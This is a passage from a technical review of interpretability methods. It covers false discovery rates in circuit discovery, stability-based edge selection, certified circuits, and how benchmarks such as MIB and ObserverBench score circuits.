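This interval is too narrow to limit false discoveries. The spread of bootstrap scores, σ, already estimates the standard error of the edge's average score, so there is no reason to divide it by √τ. With the ten datasets that Nikankin and colleagues used, the division makes the interval about three times too narrow. If the threshold is zero, an edge with no average effect would pass more than half the time. With 100 datasets it would pass more than 80% of the time, so adding datasets makes the filter more lenient. Leaving out the division would fix this for a single edge, but a scan of many edges would still need a correction for multiple testing.

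The filter was meant to build better circuits, with mixed results. In all six validation comparisons, using the filter alone improved a score that rewards strong task performance, but in four of them it also made the circuit match the full model's behaviour less closely.

### Stability selection

Statisticians have a version of this idea with a real error bound. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a selection method on many random halves of the data and keep the variables that it selects in at least a share t of them. If the method selects q of p variables on average, the expected number of false selections V satisfies

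E[V] ≤ q² / ((2t − 1)p).

For example, if a search selects 100 of 9,500 edges on average and the researcher keeps those that appear in 90% of the halves, the bound is 100²/(0.8 × 9,500), or about 1.3 false edges. If the researcher keeps 76 edges, that would be about 2% of them.

The bound requires the method to do no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. It also requires the absent variables to be exchangeable, so the method must not tend to favour some of them over others. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that this assumption is stronger than one would wish. Edges are unlikely to satisfy it, since a component with large outputs may get high scores on every sample. The biased scan, which violates the assumption, selects 546 edges each time, so the bound is 39 false edges, but the same 470 absent edges pass in every half.

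*Variable selection with error control* (2011) removes both assumptions by instead bounding the number of variables on the final list that the underlying method rarely selects. As *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out, this no longer limits the number of false selections. An edge that doesn't exist isn't counted as an error if the method selects it every time.

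*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the idea to the analyst's settings instead of the data. It prunes one attribution graph with several combinations of thresholds and keeps only the edges that survive every time. The combinations must not just run from lenient to strict, or the result would be the strictest circuit. In a test on 20 prompts, patching the surviving components moved the output towards the intended answer about 12 times as far as patching other components with similar influence scores.

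Parekh says that the method doesn't control the FDR, because a fixed set of thresholds is not a random sample. It also fails to control the FDR because every version comes from the same attribution graph, so an edge that is strong in the graph but absent from the model survives in all of them. In one experiment, edges that survived all 25 combinations had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one, which suggests that the procedure mostly selects edges with high scores.

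### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee of stability. They delete each example from the dataset with probability d, run any search algorithm on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge is "in" if the algorithm selects it with probability above τ and "out" if it rejects it with probability above τ, and otherwise the method abstains. The verdicts hold for any change of up to r examples, where

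r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down.

The reasoning is short. Suppose someone replaces r examples. With probability dʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the algorithm sees the same data as before. The replacement can therefore lower an edge's selection probability by at most 1 − dʳ. If it was above τ, it stays above one half as long as

τ − (1 − dʳ) ≥ 0.5,

and solving for r gives the formula. With d = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. This argument guarantees that most subsamples will still include the edge, but not that its selection probability stays above τ.

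On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit in GPT-2 small reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the edges, while the ordinary search needed 30%. On the year-comparison task, the shares were 1% and 4%. Dropping unstable edges evidently removes many that the task doesn't need, but not all of them. The 13% is roughly 4,200 of the graph's 32,500 or so edges, whereas Chen and colleagues' circuits for the same task had about 1,200, though they used a different kind of ablation.

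A stability guarantee alone implies nothing about the FDR. Listgarten and Heckerman's objection to resampling applies here too, because an algorithm that always returned every edge would get a certificate for each one. Anani and colleagues describe their guarantee as relative to a particular dataset and a particular kind of change to it. The guarantee does not cover a different ablation method or errors that the search algorithm makes on every subsample.

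Researchers can still use stability to help choose which edges to put through a resource-intensive test. They could group edges by how often they recur, then use those groups for stratified sampling. The estimate of the proportion of false edges in the list would be valid even if stable edges turned out to be no more reliable than the rest.

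## How interpretability methods are benchmarked

A benchmark compares methods on the same networks and tasks, using the same scoring rules. Most current scores describe a circuit as a whole, but a false discovery rate (FDR) requires judging whether each reported edge is correct. A method can therefore score highest on a benchmark even if nobody knows how many of its reported edges are false.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

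*MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two tracks. The circuit localization track tests methods for ranking a model's edges or components by their importance for a task. The causal variable track tests methods for finding the part of an activation vector that holds a particular quantity, such as the digit carried in a sum.

The benchmark's main tasks are the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and grade-school science questions. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of it right. The benchmark also includes an InterpBench network, whose circuit is known.

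On the language models, the circuit track measures faithfulness. Let m(C) be the average logit difference when the edges of circuit C work normally and all other edges carry activations from a counterfactual prompt. Let m(N) be the value for the intact model and m(∅) the value when every edge carries counterfactual activations. Then

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

so a circuit that favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the intact model has a faithfulness of 1.

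MIB calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots it against size. The area under this curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), for which higher is better. The area between the curve and 1 is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), for which 0 is best. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, recommend CPR for finding components that help a model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including what works against the right answer.

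### Faithful circuits with mostly useless edges

These scores depend little on false edges, as a hypothetical network illustrates. Of its 1,000 edges, 20 each contribute 5% of the logit difference and the other 980 contribute nothing.

| Circuit | Real edges | Useless edges | Faithfulness | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| B | 20 | 180 | 1.0 | 90% |
| C | 18 | 0 | 0.9 | 0% |

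Circuit B scores as well as A and better than C, although nine in ten of its edges are useless.

Scoring circuits of several sizes penalizes a method only slightly for ranking useless edges highly, even though such a method needs a larger circuit to reach full faithfulness. Suppose a method spreads the 20 real edges evenly over its top 200, so that 90% of the edges it selects are false at practically every circuit size up to 200. Its CPR is 0.90, compared with 0.99 for a perfect ranking and 0.50 for a random one.

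The penalty is small because CPR measures circuit size on a linear scale. Circuits with up to 10% of the edges account for only about 10% of the score, and circuits with up to 1% account for less than 1%. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the edges is already about 325. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 on the real benchmark, because faithfulness must rise from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the edges to all.

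### Results and the current leaderboard

Nikankin and colleagues note that the gradient method EAP-IG had the best circuit scores for most models and tasks in MIB's original comparison. In the causal variable track, researchers take the part of the activation that a method has identified, replace it with its value from another prompt, and count how often the output changes as expected. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn directions in the activations, was generally the strongest of the original methods. Sparse autoencoder features scored lower than plain dimensions of the activation vector in all 12 settings where Arad and colleagues list both.

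Arad and colleagues organised a shared task on the benchmark in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, though most entries covered only some of the models. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Nikankin and colleagues had especially good CMD scores. The organisers saw no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric.

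Nikankin and colleagues also suggest that attribution scores may not closely match the edges' true importance. When they replaced the usual greedy construction of a circuit with an exact optimisation, the resulting circuits had much higher total attribution scores but were hardly more faithful.

In the causal variable track, one team let its method use nonlinear functions of the activations. For Llama, this raised the score for locating a city's continent from 75% to 83%. But Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible functions can find nearly any variable, including ones that the model doesn't contain, so the improvement could include false discoveries. They call for further controls.

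As of September 2026, Arora and colleagues' method led the circuit leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a ranking of components by repeatedly keeping the top k, with k chosen at random, and adjusting the ranking so that those k components do the task well.

A faithfulness score of 5.6 is strange because it means that the circuits restore, on average, 5.6 times the gap in logit difference between the fully patched model and the intact one. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Leaving them out improves the circuit's performance on the task but makes it a less accurate description of the model. Arora and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a measure based on accuracy, which can't exceed 100% and gives small circuits more weight.

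Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report in *Slaying the Hydra* that their own method beats Arora and colleagues' published circuits on CMD, which counts overshooting as an error. They used MIB's public test data, so this is not an official leaderboard result. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction improved on EAP and EAP-IG on both metrics, with higher CPR and lower CMD in five of six settings.

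Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two measures of the damage from patching the circuit itself. "Kill" is the damage to the task, as a share of the damage from patching all candidate components. "Net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks, so it can detect a circuit full of general-purpose components. Neither measure detects a useless component, because patching it changes nothing on any task.

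### Recovery of known circuits

The InterpBench network allows MIB to score edges against known labels, using the area under the ROC curve. The ranking of methods can differ sharply from the ranking by faithfulness:

| Method | Area under the curve, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, indirect object in GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG with counterfactual activations | 0.71 | 0.03 |
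| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The comparison involves two different networks. The CMD tests also use counterfactual activations, which puts the version with averages at a disadvantage. Still, a much better faithfulness score on one network evidently does not guarantee better edge recovery on another.

The area under the curve doesn't measure the FDR either. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports a median area of 0.946 on held-out InterpBench cases for a model trained to predict circuits, compared with 0.926 for a control. Even with areas this high, most reported edges can be false. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the test in the running example has an area of 0.96, and 86% of the edges it reports are false. A benchmark that has labels for every edge could publish the share of reported edges that are false at each threshold.

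### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Even for choosing between whole circuits, faithfulness can be unreliable. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size on 14 tasks. Four tasks used pretrained language models with published circuits, and ten used InterpBench networks. Each circuit received two scores:

- Faithfulness was the closeness of the circuit's output probabilities to the intact model's on 100 prompts. The researchers replaced the activations on excluded edges with values from other prompts (resampling), with averages or with zeros.
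- Behaviour was, on nearly all tasks, how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts, always with resampling.

A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the worse behaviour has the higher faithfulness. To get realistic candidates, four search methods were run 30 times per task, with different prompts each time, and circuits from the same method were compared. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks.

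| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Switching from resampled activations to averages raised EAP-IG's misranking rate from 24.4% to 46.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The circuits and their behaviour scores were the same in both cases, so the switch caused the whole increase.

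Most of these EAP-IG errors were small. On average, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score gave the intact model's answer only 1.5 percentage points less often than the other circuit. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 1.4 points for a circuit that agrees 98% of the time, so many pairs were practically tied. The behaviour test also uses resampling, so it favours faithfulness scores that do the same. The rise to 46.2% shows that averages and resampling rank the same circuits differently, but it doesn't show that resampling ranks them correctly.

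Other errors were too large to dismiss as ties. Geng and colleagues also made candidate circuits without any search, by swapping some edges of a published circuit for edges outside it. On the year-comparison task, 4.4% of pairs of these candidates were misranked with resampling and 53.4% with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the higher faithfulness was less accurate by an average of 25.5 points.

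A worse circuit can still score higher than a better one when the formula for faithfulness is changed. For circuits that the search methods found on the language-model tasks, all three formulas gave the worse circuit the higher score in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%).

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced activations, which put the circuit in conditions that don't occur in the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both the original prompts and new ones, and restored the intact model's activations on some of the excluded edges. For 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so some reversals may be due to chance, but the result supports their explanation for most of these pairs.

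Geng and colleagues' InterpBench results also show that a circuit can reproduce the intact model's answers and still contain false edges. On one network, the known circuit gave the intact model's answer 97.8% of the time, while 30 different circuits found by EAP-IG averaged 100%. Each of the 30 had as many edges as the known circuit, so at least 29 of them contain edges outside it. Those edges are almost certainly false, because Geng and colleagues had already counted every edge leaving a component of the known circuit as part of it. On all ten networks, the EAP-IG circuits matched the intact model at least as well, on average, as the known circuit.

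### ObserverBench

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tests whether an estimate of a component's effect helps someone choose an intervention. It fixes the available measurements, the allowed interventions and the rule for choosing between them, then evaluates the choices on new cases.

One task uses Qwen2.5-7B. A prompt lists pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green" and later repeats "B", after which the model should favour "blue" over the other two colours. Erramilli kept the 85% of prompts that passed checks set in advance, mainly that the model already favoured the right value clearly, and used separate sets of prompts for each step:

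1. Rank all 784 attention heads by how much they attend to the right value compared with the other two.
2. Ablate each of the top 32 heads separately.
3. Select eight heads, at most two per layer, by the lower end of the confidence interval for each head's effect.
4. Ablate all eight together on 256 new prompts, and compare the result with eight matched heads from the same layers.

In the last step, the selected heads lowered the model's preference for the right value by 3.45 logits and the matched heads by 0.17. This is strong evidence that the group matters for the task, but not that each of the eight heads does.

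Erramilli then measured all 256 combinations of the eight heads, used half to fit a prediction, and tested it on the other half. Adding up the heads' separate effects gave an average error of 0.121 logits. A model that also allowed for interactions between pairs reduced the error to 0.040.

These measurements could also show whether each of the eight heads matters. For any head, the 256 combinations form 128 pairs that differ only in whether that head is ablated. A researcher could use these pairs to count how many of the eight have an average effect below δ, and to check whether a head matters only when others are missing. But the benchmark doesn't report what share of the eight are false discoveries, and that share wouldn't cover the 752 heads that nobody ablated individually.

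Predicting the effects of ablations more accurately doesn't always lead to better choices of what to ablate. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Erramilli looked for a combination of heads whose ablation would lower the logit difference by a target amount on every prompt. Allowing for interactions between heads reduced the error in predicted average effects by 19%, but the chosen ablations still missed their targets by 1.015 logits, compared with 1.016 without interactions.

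The average effect omits how much the effect varies between prompts. If the target is 1 logit, an ablation that lowers the difference by 1 every time is perfect, while one that alternates between 0 and 2 has the same average and always misses. Erramilli writes the average miss as

average miss = |average effect − target| + penalty for variation.

Predicting the miss directly, instead of the average effect, reduced the miss by 18.5% in a later test with a target of 1 logit. But with a target of 0.5 logits, the method's choices missed by 46% more than ablating nothing did.

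### What each kind of score can detect

| Score | Can it expose a false edge? | Can it expose a missed edge? | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of a known circuit | Yes, if the labels are right | Yes, if the labels are right | Mostly built networks |
| Faithfulness | Only if keeping the edge disturbs the behaviour | Only if no retained edge does the same job | Any network |
| Prediction of new interventions | Yes, if some interventions isolate the edge | Only among the edges included in the tests | Any network |

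Only testing whether a method recovers a known circuit gives an FDR directly, but that FDR applies to the network built with the circuit, not to a language model. On ordinary networks, testing predictions about interventions comes closest. The reported claim "this edge has an effect above δ" is a prediction, and a path-patching experiment on new prompts can show whether it is false. A low average prediction error isn't enough, because if 99% of candidate edges have no effect, a method that predicts zero for every candidate will have a low average error while missing every edge that has an effect.

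Some recent projects try to make evaluation harder to pass. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that offers six diagnostics in place of a single faithfulness score. The BlackboxNLP workshop's 2026 reproducibility challenge invited researchers to retest published findings with other metrics and stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones. These checks can expose weak methods, but estimating an FDR still requires judging whether individual edges are true or false discoveries.

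### What a benchmark must publish for an FDR

The methods for estimating a false share from validated cases imply a short list of requirements.

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Every candidate edge, including any that a first screening removed | To calculate the base rate and the share of candidates reported, and to judge whether the result applies to another model |
| Every reported edge, with its score | To draw a random sample from the list and recalculate the result at other thresholds |
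| The threshold, and when the researchers chose it | To rule out a threshold chosen to make the validated edges look good |
| The verdict on every validated edge, including undecided ones, with the test and δ | To know what counts as false and to calculate the uncertainty |
| The rule for selecting edges to validate, with each edge's chance of selection | To weight the verdicts so that they represent the whole list |

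MIB already collects most of what the table lists. Its graphs define the candidates, entrants can upload a score for every edge, and the organisers set the circuit sizes in advance. For the language models, only the last two rows are missing.

The organisers could add them with moderate effort. In GPT-2 small, the nine circuit sizes below 100% divide the ranked edges into the top 32, the next 33, the next 97, the next 163 and so on. Validating all of the first 65 edges and a random 50 from each of the other seven groups would take 415 path-patching tests, covering about 1.3% of the graph's edges. These tests would give an estimate for every circuit size.

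For example, suppose that 2 of the top 32 edges are false, 5 of the next 33, 15 of the 50 sampled from the next 97, and 30 of the 50 sampled from the next 163. (These counts are invented.) The estimated number of false edges in the 325-edge circuit is then

2 + 5 + 97 × 15/50 + 163 × 30/50 ≈ 134,

or 41% of the circuit, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

This is the share of false edges in one circuit. To estimate an FDR, the organisers would also have to run each method several times on fresh prompts, as Geng and colleagues did with 30 runs per task, and validate a sample of edges from each run. They should draw the samples only after entrants submit their rankings, so that entrants can't tune their methods to the edges being checked.
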